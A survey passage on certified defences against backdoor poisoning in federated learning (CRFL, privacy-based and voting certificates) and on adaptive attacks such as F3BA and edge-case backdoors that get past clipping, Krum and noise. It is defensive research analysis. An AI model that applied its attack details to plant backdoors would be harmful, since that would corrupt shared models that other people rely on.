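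Certifying the single white pixel would require raising the noise level σ to 0.38, which would also change the vote shares. A logistic regression model for the MNIST digits has 7,850 weights, so the noise vector would have a norm of about 33. Unless the weights are very large, the noisy copies' votes would be almost random, and no class would have a clear lead.

Estimating the vote from samples reduces the radius further. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, requires a correction of about 0.06 to each share for 1,000 copies and a tolerance of 0.001. Observed shares of 0.70 and 0.10 become 0.64 and 0.16, so the tolerated divergence falls from 0.316 to 0.177 and the radius shrinks by a quarter. Even if all 1,000 copies agreed, the tolerated divergence would be only 0.75.

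### Do later clean rounds help?

Each clean round after an attack multiplies the divergence by $2\Phi(\rho/\sigma)-1$, which suggests that the attack's effect fades and that a server could enlarge its certificates by training for longer. The factor depends only on ρ/σ. At ρ/σ = 3 it is 0.9973, so 100 clean rounds reduce the divergence to 0.76 of its original value. The radius is inversely proportional to the square root of the divergence, so it grows by 14%. Doubling it would take more than 500 clean rounds.

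Even this modest gain would need an impractical amount of noise. For the MNIST model, which has 7,850 weights, σ = ρ/3 gives a noise vector with a norm of about 30ρ, or 30 times the largest model norm that clipping allows. If the noise norm were at most ρ, ρ/σ would be at least 89, and the factor would differ from 1 by less than 10⁻¹⁷⁰⁰. At any noise level that leaves the model usable, later training therefore does practically nothing to strengthen the proven guarantee.

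This arithmetic is not in the CRFL paper, but it fits the experiments by Xie and colleagues, in which more training rounds did not enlarge the radius. Backdoors do often fade under honest training, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues observed, but the proof accounts only for the forgetting that noise causes.

This part of the proof also doesn't match what the server does. The factor comes from averaging over the noise of every training round, but the server trains only once and redraws only the last noise. With a convex loss, a simpler argument covers the single run. If the clean and attacked runs use the same random draws, clean training steps, averaging and clipping never move the two models further apart, so the final models are no further apart than they were after the attack. The noise added for the vote then gives the same limit on the divergence without the factor, which hardly changes the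 radius because the factor is practically 1. The guarantee then refers to a clean run with the same random draws.

### The experiments with CRFL

Xie and colleagues tested the method on two sets of handwritten characters, MNIST and EMNIST, and on LOAN, a set of financial records for predicting loan status. They used logistic regression for all three tasks because its loss is convex, so the theorem applies. They report certified accuracy at each radius, which is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius at least that large. This share falls as the radius grows.

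More noise raises this curve at large radii, because it extends the certificates of inputs with a clear majority, but lowers it at small radii, because accuracy falls. The best noise level therefore depends on the size of the attack.

Xie and colleagues also replaced plain averaging with RFA (robust federated aggregation) and obtained larger radii. RFA computes a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. One extreme update can move an ordinary average any distance, but each update pulls on the geometric median with the same force, however far away it is. In practice, the server computes the median as a weighted average that gives distant updates small weights. A boosted malicious update therefore has a smaller share $s_i$, and if that share falls to a fifth of its previous value, the formula gives a radius five times as large.

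The derivation assumes that the aggregation weights are the same in the clean and the poisoned run. Under RFA they depend on the updates, so a malicious update also changes the weights of honest clients, and the simple formula leaves out this effect. RFA would also reduce the weight of a malicious update much less if the attacker kept that update close to the honest ones.

The radius that CRFL certifies can be very small in practice. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) tested CRFL against a backdoor attack designed without reference to the server's aggregation rule. CRFL could not certify any test input, on any of the paper's datasets, for a trigger with an L2 norm above 0.0035. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 steps, changing one value by one step has an L2 norm of 0.0039. The certified radius grew with the number of clients,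 as the formula predicts, but shrank with the number of training rounds. The paper attributes the shrinkage to the attack's persistence, since the attack has more chances to act in a longer training run.

An attack can fail even when the certified radius is small. Inputs without a certificate may still receive the right label, and most probably do when the attack is weak. But a server that adopts CRFL for its guarantee gains very little if the guarantee covers only changes smaller than one brightness step of one pixel.

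### What the certificate takes for granted

The proof needs a convex loss to keep the poisoned and clean local models from drifting apart during training. Logistic regression has one, but neural networks generally don't. Two nearly identical networks can end up far apart after a few training steps, so a small change to the data can have a large effect. CRFL's clipping, noise and voting still work on a neural network, but the formula no longer gives a valid certificate.

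The certificate also assumes that all malicious clients attack only once, in the same round, so it does not cover a persistent attacker. If the shifts from 100 attack rounds add up, the radius falls to a hundredth of its value, or 0.00027 in the example above at σ = 0.01.

To compute CRFL's certified radius, the server needs values for the number of malicious clients, the boost, the number of local steps and the share of poisoned examples, none of which it can observe. It can assume the worst case for some of these, for example that malicious clients poison all of their data. But the boost has no maximum unless the server also clips individual updates. If the operator assumes a boost of 20 and the attacker uses 100, the true radius is a fifth of the certified one. Certificates stated as a number of malicious clients can avoid this problem by starting from a limit on what each client contributes.

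In Xie and colleagues' definition, the size of the alteration includes changes to both an example's features and its label. The label has to be included because a wrong label changes the gradient even if the image stays the same. If the labels are vectors with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, as is usual in classification, changing one label is an alteration of size $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. A radius below that covers no attack that relabels its examples, however faint the trigger. Scaling the labels down wouldn't help, because *L* would rise as the label changes shrank. Descriptions of CRFL often measure only the pixels, which makes its certificates look much stronger than they are.

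The certificate compares a boosted update from poisoned data with an equally boosted update from clean data, not with ordinary honest participation. According to the formula, an alteration of size zero does not shift the model, even when the client boosts its update a hundredfold. This can only be true if the clean run contains the same boost. The guarantee therefore does not cover damage that the boost does by itself.

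The certificate guarantees that the two models agree, not that they are correct. If clean training would have mislabelled an image, poisoned training may mislabel it in the same way, and the certificate will still be valid. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because it counts only correct predictions, but the server can measure it only on labelled test data. For an image that carries the trigger, the certificate guarantees the label that the clean model would give to the image with the trigger, not the label of the image without it. These labels will usually be the same if the trigger is a small mark that the clean model never learned to respond to, but a large sticker could cause any model to mislabel the image.

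### An attack on CRFL with neural networks

Fang and Chen (2023) tested CRFL outside these conditions in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and the larger ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs with more classes than CIFAR-10. Four of the 20 clients were malicious, and the server picked participants at random. The trigger was a 3 × 3 pixel square for CIFAR-10 and a 4 × 4 pixel square for Tiny-ImageNet.

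Many weights in a network hardly matter for ordinary accuracy, and the F3BA attack exploits this without boosting its updates. The malicious clients change the signs of a small fraction of these weights so that the network reacts more strongly to the trigger, and they adapt the trigger to the network at the same time. Honest training makes little use of these weights, so it does little to undo the change.

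At a noise level of 0.001, the attack succeeded almost every time on both datasets. An earlier attack that splits the trigger over several clients and another that targets weights honest clients rarely change both failed on Tiny-ImageNet at the same noise level. The split-trigger attack also failed there without any defence, so its failure is not evidence that CRFL works.

Fang and Chen also used CRFL to measure how much each part of the attack contributed. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training on poisoned examples reached a success rate of 87% after 50 rounds, and the complete attack reached 99%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the harder task, ordinary training reached 51%. Changing signs as well raised this to 71%, and adapting the trigger raised it to 99%, so adapting the trigger added more than changing signs.

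Fang and Chen then raised the noise until the computed radius exceeded the norm of the trigger in every round. The backdoor failed in most rounds, but the model lost nearly half of its accuracy compared with plain federated averaging, which reached 72% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on Tiny-ImageNet without attacks. They still recommend CRFL, along with the aggregation rule Bulyan, for cases where accuracy is more than sufficient or matters less than security.

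These results do not contradict the theorem, because the experiments did not meet its assumptions. The networks were not convex, the malicious clients could attack whenever the server selected them, and they changed weights directly instead of only training on altered examples. At the low noise level, the trigger was also larger than the computed radius, so the certificate would not have covered it even if the assumptions had held. The result at the high noise level does not confirm the theorem either. A radius computed for a neural network is not a guarantee, and noise strong enough to halve a model's accuracy could well disrupt a backdoor even without a certificate.

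The loss of accuracy points to a problem that a better proof for neural networks would not remove. The shift that a vote can tolerate is proportional to σ, but at a given σ, the norm of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. When σ is 0.001, the norm is 0.09 in the MNIST model and about 3.3 in ResNet-18, which has roughly 11 million weights. A large network would therefore have to withstand far more total noise than a small one for the same protection against a given shift.

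### Later certificates

*A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) derives the same kind of radius for a different aggregation method. Much as in CRFL, the radius grows with the noise level and shrinks with more attackers, a larger boost, a larger poisoned share, a larger aggregation weight and a looser clipping threshold. The paper takes the largest radius of any test input as the radius of the whole model. This is misleading, because it guarantees only that one input has a certificate of that size. Certified accuracy at several radii is more informative.

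Other research has changed where noise is added and how much each input receives. Qiao and colleagues point out that a fixed noise level ignores how widely inputs vary in their distance from the boundary between classes. Their method adds less noise to inputs near the boundary, where it would flip the label, and more to inputs far from it, where it can extend the certificate. It uses a new certification procedure to keep the certified regions of different inputs from overlapping. A federated server could not adopt the method directly, because it retrains several models on noisy data, but their criticism of fixed noise also applies to CRFL's single σ. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) combines noise on model parameters with random changes to the test text. It defends against backdoors already present in a pre-trained language model before fine-tuning,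 a setting with one trainer and no malicious clients.

CRFL's certificate covers limited changes to the training data, but not the trigger's change to a test image. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) covers both in one certificate. It uses privacy profiles, which give the smallest δ a randomised procedure achieves at each ε. These profiles carry more information than a single divergence, and one can combine them numerically even when training and testing use different kinds of noise. The paper applies this approach to DP-SGD, the private form of stochastic gradient descent, and to a method that trains separate models on separate parts of the data, adding noise to the test inputs in both cases. Its experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10 but not federated training.

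*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) generalises the kind of argument behind CRFL. Its certificates depend on the attack and the noise only through bounds on a family of divergences that includes Kullback–Leibler, and these bounds can be combined over several steps of randomisation. It can therefore handle kinds of noise and attack that earlier certificates against poisoning could not, because most of those relied on random subsets of the data or random label changes. In CRFL, for vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1, a more precise choice of divergence could raise 0.79σ to at most 0.90σ, which would increase the radius by about 14%. Larger gains would have to come from a tighter bound on how far the attack moves the model.

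## How many malicious clients can a certificate tolerate?

CRFL's guarantee holds only if malicious clients alter their training data within a limit, which the server cannot check. The number of clients an attacker controls is easier to estimate. Two other kinds of certificate guarantee robustness against up to a given number of malicious clients, whatever updates those clients send. One kind follows from user-level differential privacy, and the other from a vote among models trained on different clients.

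### From privacy to a certified prediction

User-level differential privacy limits how much one client can change the probability of any outcome of training, such as the model misclassifying a certain image. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) turns this limit into a certificate. It assumes a trusted server that runs DP-FedAvg, clipping each update and adding noise. The certificate holds even if a malicious client falsifies its data, scales up its update or sends an arbitrary vector, because the server clips every update it receives.

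Since private training is random, the certificate applies to an average over many training runs. For a given input, let $F_c(D)$ be the average confidence that models trained on the data *D* assign to class *c*. The confidences lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the prediction is the class with the highest average. Call this class A and the runner-up B, and let *D′* be the data after one client turns malicious.

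The privacy guarantee covers the probability that a model's confidence exceeds any given threshold. Integrating over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives the same guarantee for the average confidence:

$$F_c(D) \le e^{\varepsilon}F_c(D') + \delta, \qquad F_c(D') \le e^{\varepsilon}F_c(D) + \delta$$

At worst, then, the attack lowers the confidence in A to $(F_A-\delta)/e^{\varepsilon}$ and raises the confidence in B to $e^{\varepsilon}F_B+\delta$. Class A stays ahead if the first number is larger than the second, which is the case when

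$$F_A > e^{2\varepsilon}F_B + (1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is squared because the attack can lower the model's confidence in one class and raise it in the other. The condition is therefore very hard to meet when privacy is weak. At the ε of 4.6 that McMahan and colleagues achieved for their word predictor, certifying a prediction against a single user would require almost 10,000 times as much confidence in the leading word as in the runner-up.

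### From one client to several

Group privacy extends the guarantee to *k* malicious clients by changing them one at a time. Each change multiplies the probabilities by up to $e^{\varepsilon}$ and adds δ, and it also multiplies the δ terms left by the earlier changes. After *k* changes, ε has become *kε* and δ has become

$$\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

Putting these values into the condition for one client and solving for *k* gives the certified number

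$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{F_A\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

The prediction cannot change if *k* is less than *K*. With ε = 0.6298, δ = 0.0029 and average confidences of 0.99 and 0.01, the fraction is 0.8714/0.0117, or about 75. Its logarithm is 4.31, and dividing by 1.26 gives *K* = 3.4, so the certificate covers three malicious clients. That is 1.5% of the 200 clients in the experiment that used these privacy values. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.1, *K* falls to 1.7 and the certificate covers only one malicious client.

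The total number of clients does not appear in the formula. A federation of a million phones with the same ε, δ and confidences would also be certified against only three malicious phones. A large population helps indirectly, because the server needs less noise for the same ε, but an attacker with a small collection of phones would still exceed the limit.

The number of malicious clients a certificate tolerates also depends on what counts as one change to the dataset. McMahan and colleagues define it as adding or removing one user. Compromising an existing client counts as two changes, because a malicious contribution replaces an honest one, and it can move the clipped sum by up to 2*M*. Xie and colleagues compare runs in which malicious clients have replaced honest ones, but they scale the noise to a change of *M*. If ε covers only adding or removing a client, the example above certifies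 one compromised client instead of three, though it still certifies three attackers who join in addition to the honest clients.

Group privacy also gives loose bounds, because it applies to any private method and ignores the kind of noise. Xie and colleagues derive a second version of the certificate from Rényi differential privacy, which measures privacy with a family of divergences. In that version, *k* clients multiply the divergence by $3^k$, or 81 for four clients. When the noise is Gaussian and every client takes part, a direct calculation gives a factor of only 16, because four clients can shift the sum four times as far as one and the divergence grows with the square of the shift. The method of proof is therefore part of the reason the certified numbers are small. The privacy profiles in the 2026 work on the primal-dual view of privacy keep more information than one pair of ε and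 δ, so using them might raise those numbers somewhat.

### Why the best ε lies in the middle

Less noise makes the model more confident but raises ε, and both affect *K*. Xie and colleagues report the accuracy of their digit model at several noise levels. The last column of the table applies their formula to an ideal case in which the model is always completely confident, so it gives the most that any input could achieve:

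| Noise multiplier | ε | Clean accuracy | Most clients the formula could certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.28 | 72.8% | 8 |
| 2.3 | 0.42 | 89.2% | 6 |
| 1.8 | 0.63 | 97.4% | 4 |
| 1.5 | 0.87 | 98.9% | 3 |
| 1.0 | 1.85 | 99.6% | 2 |
| 0.6 | 4.89 | 99.7% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 | 99.7% | 0 |

The model at the bottom of the table performs very well, but the formula cannot certify it against even one malicious client. At the top, the formula would allow eight, but a model with that much noise rarely makes confident predictions. If its average confidences were 0.73 and 0.27, *K* would be only 1.7. In the experiments, the certified number of clients on this task was highest at ε = 0.63.

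The values in the last column are finite because of δ. Without it, a runner-up with zero confidence would make *K* infinite. Xie and colleagues set δ to about $1/N^{1.1}$, which is 0.0029 for 200 clients. A smaller δ would raise the maximum *K*, but the same noise would then correspond to a larger ε.

### What the experiments certified

The main experiments used tasks with two classes. The models had to tell 0s from 1s in MNIST, airplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, and positive from negative tweets in Sent140. The image tasks had 200 clients each, and Sent140 had 805, one per Twitter account.

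On MNIST, the best setting certified some inputs against about four malicious clients, with a clean accuracy of 97%. Elsewhere the paper reports a maximum of about five at an ε of roughly 0.4, which conflicts with its claim that the number peaks at an ε of 0.63. Either way, the limit is around 2% of the clients.

The other two tasks needed a much smaller ε, which lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the largest certified number of malicious clients came at ε = 0.145, where accuracy was 64%, compared with 82% without noise. On Sent140, it came at ε = 0.224, and accuracy at almost the same ε was 55%, compared with 64% without noise. Guessing would be right about half the time if the classes were balanced, so a certificate for the Sent140 model protects very little.

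Training was also unusually short, with three rounds for digits and tweets and one for photographs. The photograph model was pretrained on the related CIFAR-100 dataset without any privacy protection. On Sent140, ten clients took part in each round, and a given account had less than a 4% chance of taking part in any of them. Such rare participation helps keep ε small, but each attacker would have many more chances to take part if a model needed thousands of rounds.

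Xie and colleagues also attacked the photograph model to see how it did beyond the certified range. They used two attacks that optimise the malicious updates, a backdoor, and an attack that swaps labels, and they boosted the last two by a factor of 100. For the private method, they averaged the predictions of 100 models. At ε = 0.32 its accuracy without an attack was 85.2%:

| Malicious clients out of 200 | Certified accuracy | Private method, worst attack | Plain averaging, worst attack |
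|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.5% | 85.1% | 65.5% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 83.9% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 83.4% | 54.4% |
| 10 | 0% | 82.4% | 51.2% |

The private models withstood these attacks even with far more malicious clients than the certificates covered. Six robust aggregation rules, including Multi-Krum and the geometric median RFA, were about as accurate under attack but gave no certificate. Measured accuracy may exceed certified accuracy because the proof is too cautious or because stronger attacks exist than those tested. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

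The certified number also varied at a fixed ε. Clipping the whole update at a fixed bound gave the largest number for digits, while clipping at the median norm did best for photographs and tweets. The median reveals a little about the clients, so the stated privacy and the certificate are both slightly overstated for the median variants. The certified number fell when the clients' data differed more, because the models became less confident. It was also small with all ten classes of digits or photographs, because the models needed a larger ε to stay reasonably accurate.

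The same theorem applies to privacy for single training examples, where *k* counts poisoned examples instead of clients. This variant requires malicious clients to follow the training protocol and add their own noise. At an ε of about 0.4 on digits, it certified roughly 12 poisoned examples. At a similar ε, client-level privacy certified about five malicious clients, who could poison all their data. Xie and colleagues put this at 1,250 examples, though dividing the 0s and 1s of MNIST among 200 clients gives about 60 each, or 300 for five clients. Even 300 is about 25 times the number certified by example-level privacy.

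### The cost of training a thousand models

No one can calculate the average confidence over all possible training runs exactly, so Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models and averaged their confidences. Clipping and noise barely slowed training, with a round on Sent140 taking 6.11 seconds instead of 6.06. But a thousand runs of three rounds each take about five hours, and for a model that trains for weeks, a thousand runs would take decades unless they ran in parallel. More graphics processors make that possible in a simulation, but in a real federation each client's phone would have to train many models at once.

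Repeating the training also weakens privacy, because every run uses the same clients' data. Under the simplest rule, which adds the privacy losses together, 1,000 models with ε = 0.63 each have a combined ε of 630, too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. The certificate relies on the ε of a single run, so the guarantee against attackers can be sound even when honest clients have no useful privacy guarantee.

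Training fewer models preserves more privacy but makes the estimate less certain. With 1,000 models and 99% certainty, Hoeffding's inequality, which CRFL also uses, gives a correction of 0.048 to each estimate. In the worked example, this lowers the confidence of 0.99 to 0.942 and raises the confidence of 0.01 to 0.058, which reduces *K* from 3.4 to 2.2. With 100 models, *K* falls to 1.3, so the certificate covers one client instead of the three it would cover without the correction.

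Xie and colleagues give one compromise for the photograph task. Seventy models, each with ε = 0.145, gave a total ε of about 10.2 and a certificate covering up to about four malicious clients with 80% certainty. The model was right 64% of the time in this setting, and a total ε of 10.2 is still a weak privacy guarantee.

The certificate does not apply to a server that trains once and deploys the resulting model, because the theorem concerns the average prediction. An individual model's prediction may differ from that average.

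### Can the server check the condition?

The formula uses the confidences of models trained on clean data, but the server's models may already be poisoned. The privacy guarantee works in both directions, however, and the proofs by Xie and colleagues use the fact that *D* and *D′* are interchangeable. The server can therefore calculate *K* from the models it has. If *K* is 3.4 and at most three clients are malicious, clean training would have given the same label.

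Attackers within the limit cannot cause a false certificate, but they can make a certificate harder to obtain. In the worst case, *k* malicious clients divide the fraction in the formula by $e^{2k\varepsilon}$, which lowers the calculated *K* by exactly *k*. Suppose clean models would have given a *K* of 3.4 and two clients are malicious. The two clients cannot change the label, but the server may calculate a *K* of only 1.4 and certify the label against just one client. To be sure of certifying a prediction against *k* clients while *k* clients attack, the server needs a clean *K* of more than 2*k*. Published certified accuracies come from models trained without an attack. They correctly measure how many predictions the attack cannot change, but a server under attack may be able to prove this for far fewer.

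The server still has to assume a maximum number of malicious clients, because it cannot infer the number from the updates or the confidences. As with CRFL, the guarantee also does not ensure that clean training would have labelled an image correctly.

### A limit on the attack's success

Private training also guarantees a limit on how well an attack works overall. This guarantee builds on Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), who showed that private learners resist data poisoning when a single party trains a regression model. Xie and colleagues extended the result from poisoned examples to malicious clients.

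Let *C* be the attacker's loss, a measure of how far the finished model is from doing what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, it could be the model's average error when the "correct" answer for every triggered input is the target class. The lower the loss, the better the backdoor works. Let *J* be the average of *C* over training runs. If *C* always lies between 0 and some maximum $C_{\max}$, then

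$$J(D') \;\ge\; e^{-k\varepsilon}J(D) - \frac{1-e^{-k\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta\,C_{\max}$$

Ignoring δ, each malicious client can reduce the attacker's loss by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. At ε = 0.63, the attacker needs at least four malicious clients to cut the loss to a tenth of its original value.

The theorem also covers losses below zero, and this makes it possible to limit the attack success rate directly. If the loss is minus the success rate, the average success rate after the attack is at most

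$$e^{k\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{clean}} + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

If clean models assign 1% of triggered images to the target class, with ε and δ as in the worked example, one malicious client can raise this to at most 2.2%, three to 8.5% and six to 58%. For seven, the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit. These limits apply to the average over training runs. An average of 8.5% would allow the backdoor to work perfectly in one run out of twelve and not at all in the others, so an operator who trains only once could still get a model in which it works perfectly.

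Unlike the certified number, this guarantee improves steadily as ε falls. This is partly trivial, because enough noise makes the model useless to everyone, including the attacker. In the experiments, the proven limit was close to the measured loss when there were few malicious clients and the attack was strong, but the two were further apart with more malicious clients. Boosting the updates by a factor of 50 or 100 made little difference, as expected when the server clips them.

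An operator can't calculate the limit in advance for a trigger that nobody has seen, because the limit depends on how clean models respond to that trigger. *FLIP* addresses triggers more directly by having honest clients try to reconstruct possible triggers and train the model to resist them. Its theory guarantees a lower attack success rate without a loss of clean accuracy, but it doesn't certify how many malicious clients the model can tolerate.

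### Certificates by voting

A server can also limit malicious clients by restricting which models they help train. In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) train many separate global models, each on a random subset of the clients, and let the models vote on every input. A malicious client may completely take over any model it helps train, but it has no influence on the others. Their security proof needs neither clipping nor noise and holds for any method of training within a subset.

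Suppose there are *N* clients, *k* of them malicious, and each subset contains *u* clients. Of all possible subsets, the share with at least one malicious member is

$$1-\binom{N-k}{u}\Big/\binom{N}{u}$$

In the worst case, every model trained on such a subset voted for the leading class A before the attack and votes for the runner-up B after it. This share of the votes then moves from A to B, so the gap between them shrinks by twice as much. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares without an attack, the label stays the same as long as

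$$p_A - p_B > 2\left(1-\binom{N-k}{u}\Big/\binom{N}{u}\right)$$

The certified number is the largest *k* for which this holds. Cao and colleagues prove that no larger number can be certified without further assumptions about how the models are trained, because with any more malicious clients, the label changes or the vote ends in a tie under some training method.

The smaller experiment illustrates the formula. Its 30 clients were people carrying phones whose motion sensors recorded activities such as walking and sitting. They form 435 possible pairs, few enough to train a model for every pair. Eight malicious clients leave 231 pairs untouched, or 53%, and nine leave 210, or 48%. A unanimous vote can therefore survive eight malicious clients but not nine, and the measured certified accuracy did fall to zero at nine.

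With more clients, training a model on every possible subset is impractical, because even 100 clients form 17 trillion subsets of ten. Cao and colleagues instead divided the MNIST images among 1,000 clients and trained 500 models, each on a random subset of ten clients. The certified accuracy was 88% with 20 malicious clients and fell to zero at 61.

The number 61 comes almost entirely from the arithmetic of the vote. With subsets of ten, a unanimous vote over all possible models would withstand 66 malicious clients. But Cao and colleagues sample only 500 models and allow a total error probability of 0.1%, divided over 10,000 test images. Even when all 500 agree, they can conclude only that at least 96.8% of all possible models do. The formula then gives a limit of 60. Training 1,000 models instead of 500 improved the result only slightly.

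Larger subsets of clients give more accurate models, but each subset is more likely to include a malicious client, so certified accuracy falls faster as the number of malicious clients grows. An ordinary global model, trained on all clients, is more accurate when there is no attack. However, its certified accuracy is zero if even one client is malicious, because a client whose updates are not limited can change the model arbitrarily.

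Voting still works fairly well when clients' data differ. When most examples of a digit went to one group of clients, the separate models became less accurate but made different mistakes. The certified accuracy with ten malicious clients was still 83%.

### Disjoint groups

When subsets overlap, one malicious client can spoil several models. In the MNIST experiment, each client belonged to five of the 500 subsets on average. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps random subsets as one option and adds a second that puts each client in exactly one group. The server assigns clients to groups by hashing their user IDs. Users cannot change their IDs after registering, so attackers cannot later move to a group of their choice.

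With disjoint groups, *k* malicious clients can spoil at most *k* models. If class A has $v_A$ votes and class B has $v_B$, the attack can at worst reduce the first number by *k* and increase the second by *k*. The certified number is therefore half the gap, rounded down:

$$k_{\max} = \left\lfloor\frac{v_A - v_B - t}{2}\right\rfloor$$

Here *t* is 1 if B would win a tie and 0 otherwise. The rule for ties must be fixed in advance, and FLCert chooses the class that comes first in the list of labels.

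If seven of ten groups classify an image as a car and three as a bird, one malicious client can change the vote to six to four, and two in different groups can make it five to five. A tie goes to the label that comes first in the list, so the certificate covers two malicious clients if "car" comes before "bird" and only one otherwise. Two malicious clients in the same group can change only one vote, but the certificate is based on the worst case, where they are in different groups.

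The proof requires a group without malicious members to produce the same model whether or not other groups are under attack, so FLCert fixes the random seed for each group's training. The resulting certificate is exact, whereas one based on a sample of subsets has a small probability of being wrong.

On MNIST with 1,000 clients, 500 groups and the images spread evenly, FLCert reached a certified accuracy of 81% with 100 malicious clients. That is five times as many attackers as in the 2021 experiment, at a somewhat lower accuracy. Each group had on average only two clients and about 120 images, and few tasks other than recognising digits are simple enough to learn from so little data.

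Splitting clients into disjoint groups need not increase the training work each client does. Suppose a server training one model selects 10% of the clients in each of 1,000 rounds. Each client then takes part in about 100 rounds. In a group of two, both clients can take part in every round, and if their model is ready after 100 rounds, each client does the same amount of work. Prediction takes more work, because 500 models have to classify every input. For Naseri and colleagues' word predictor, which has 10 million weights, a phone would have to store five billion weights.

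The server can also run any existing defence within each group. Cao and colleagues tried plain averaging, Krum, FLTrust and two rules based on the median or a trimmed mean. Such a defence may stop a malicious client from corrupting its group's model, but it does not raise the certified number of malicious clients, because the proof assumes that every group with a malicious member is compromised. Clipping and noise could also help in practice without raising that number.

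Plain averaging within groups is compatible with secure aggregation, because the server needs only each group's sum. But a sum over two clients hides very little, because either client can subtract its own update and recover the other's. Larger groups would protect privacy better but would produce fewer votes and smaller certificates.

### Comparing the certificates

The voting certificates tolerate far more malicious clients than those from differential privacy because each attacker only subtracts from the winning class's lead in a vote, whereas under group privacy each attacker divides the ratio between the two confidences. A few divisions can bring even a very large ratio down to one, where the certificate fails. With confidences of 0.99 and 0.01, certifying a prediction against 100 malicious clients through differential privacy would require an ε of at most 0.023, even if δ were zero.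 That is less than a tenth of the smallest ε in the digit experiment.

Voting also has a weakness in small federations, because each model learns from few clients. If 20 hospitals formed 20 groups of one, no hospital would learn from another's data. Ten groups of two would tolerate four or five malicious hospitals if the vote were unanimous, but each model would learn from only two hospitals. Differential privacy does not split the data, but with so few clients the noise it needs would ruin most models.

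Both kinds of certificate hold up to a given number of malicious clients, however few people control them. Cao and colleagues point out that an attacker can simulate many fake smartphones on one powerful computer. Each fake phone counts towards the limit, so the guarantee depends on how well the server checks who may register.

The table sets these certificates beside CRFL. The figures in the last column come from different tasks, so they indicate only the scale of each guarantee:

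| Certificate | What it limits | Main assumptions | Models trained | Largest certified attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRFL | Size of the changes to training data | Convex loss; all malicious clients attack once, in the same round; known boost | 1, with 1,000 noisy copies | Trigger with a norm of 0.0035 in a later test |
| Differential privacy, single prediction (Xie and colleagues) | Number of malicious clients | Server clips and adds noise honestly; small ε | 1,000 | About 4 of 200 clients, telling 0s from 1s |
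| Differential privacy, attacker's loss (Xie and colleagues) | Average success of the attack | As above; response of clean models to the trigger | 100 | No fixed number; the limit weakens with each client |
| Vote over random subsets (Cao and colleagues, 2021) | Number of malicious clients | Most subsets free of malicious clients; small subsets learn well enough | 500, or 435 for 30 clients | 60 of 1,000 clients on ten digits; 8 of 30 on activities |
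| Vote over disjoint groups (Cao and colleagues, 2022) | Number of malicious clients | Fixed groups and random seeds; small groups learn well enough | 500 | 100 of 1,000 clients on ten digits, at 81% certified accuracy |

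## What happens when the attacker knows the defence?

A certificate holds against every attack within its limits, but those limits are narrow and the training takes a lot of computation, so most servers would have to use clipping, noise or filtering without one. The evidence for their defence would then come from experiments, which cover only the attacks tested. An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the defence and its settings to design the attack. The norm-bounded attack of 2019 was already adaptive in this sense, because it kept every update just within the clipping bound.

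Researchers have not always adapted their attacks to the defences they were testing. A defence is weak if an attack succeeds without any knowledge of it, but it may still be weak if the attack fails, because an attacker who knew about the defence might have succeeded.

### Rare inputs that honest clients seldom correct

In Sun and colleagues' digit experiment, honest clients' correctly labelled examples worked against the backdoor. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) avoided this effect by using edge-case backdoors, which target rare inputs. Formally, each targeted input has a probability above zero but no greater than some small *p* under the usual data distribution. They exclude inputs that could never occur because these are easier to detect.

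The inputs look ordinary to a person. In the photograph task, the attacker wants the model to label Southwest Airlines aeroplanes as trucks. In the digit task, the attacker wants it to read 7s from old Swedish church records as 1s, and in the tweet task, to classify praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. In most of the tests, no honest client had any such examples.

Wang and colleagues compared three attackers. The weakest could only change a client's data. The second also controlled the client's training and kept its model within a set distance of the global model, so that clipping didn't change the update. The strongest also boosted its update, as in the norm-bounded attack. Both stronger attacks were therefore designed with the clipping bound in mind. Wang and colleagues also reduced the permitted distance until the updates got past Krum, Multi-Krum and RFA, but they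 do not describe adapting the attacks to noise.

The photograph task had 200 clients, of which ten took part in each round, and a malicious client took part in every tenth round. With the clipping bound of 2 and equal weights, that client could move the model by at most 0.2 every ten rounds. The two stronger attackers still planted the backdoor against every defence in the comparison, for both photographs and tweets. Wang and colleagues plotted these results as curves and did not list final success rates. The success rate for aeroplanes comes from 49 photographs, rotated to make 196.

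The attacker who could only change data also succeeded against clipping and RFA, though both slowed the attack down. Krum and Multi-Krum rejected this attacker's updates in the photograph task, but only Krum did in the tweet task. Krum helped the stronger attackers, because it keeps a single update per round. Whenever it chose the malicious one, the attacker's model became the global model without boosting.

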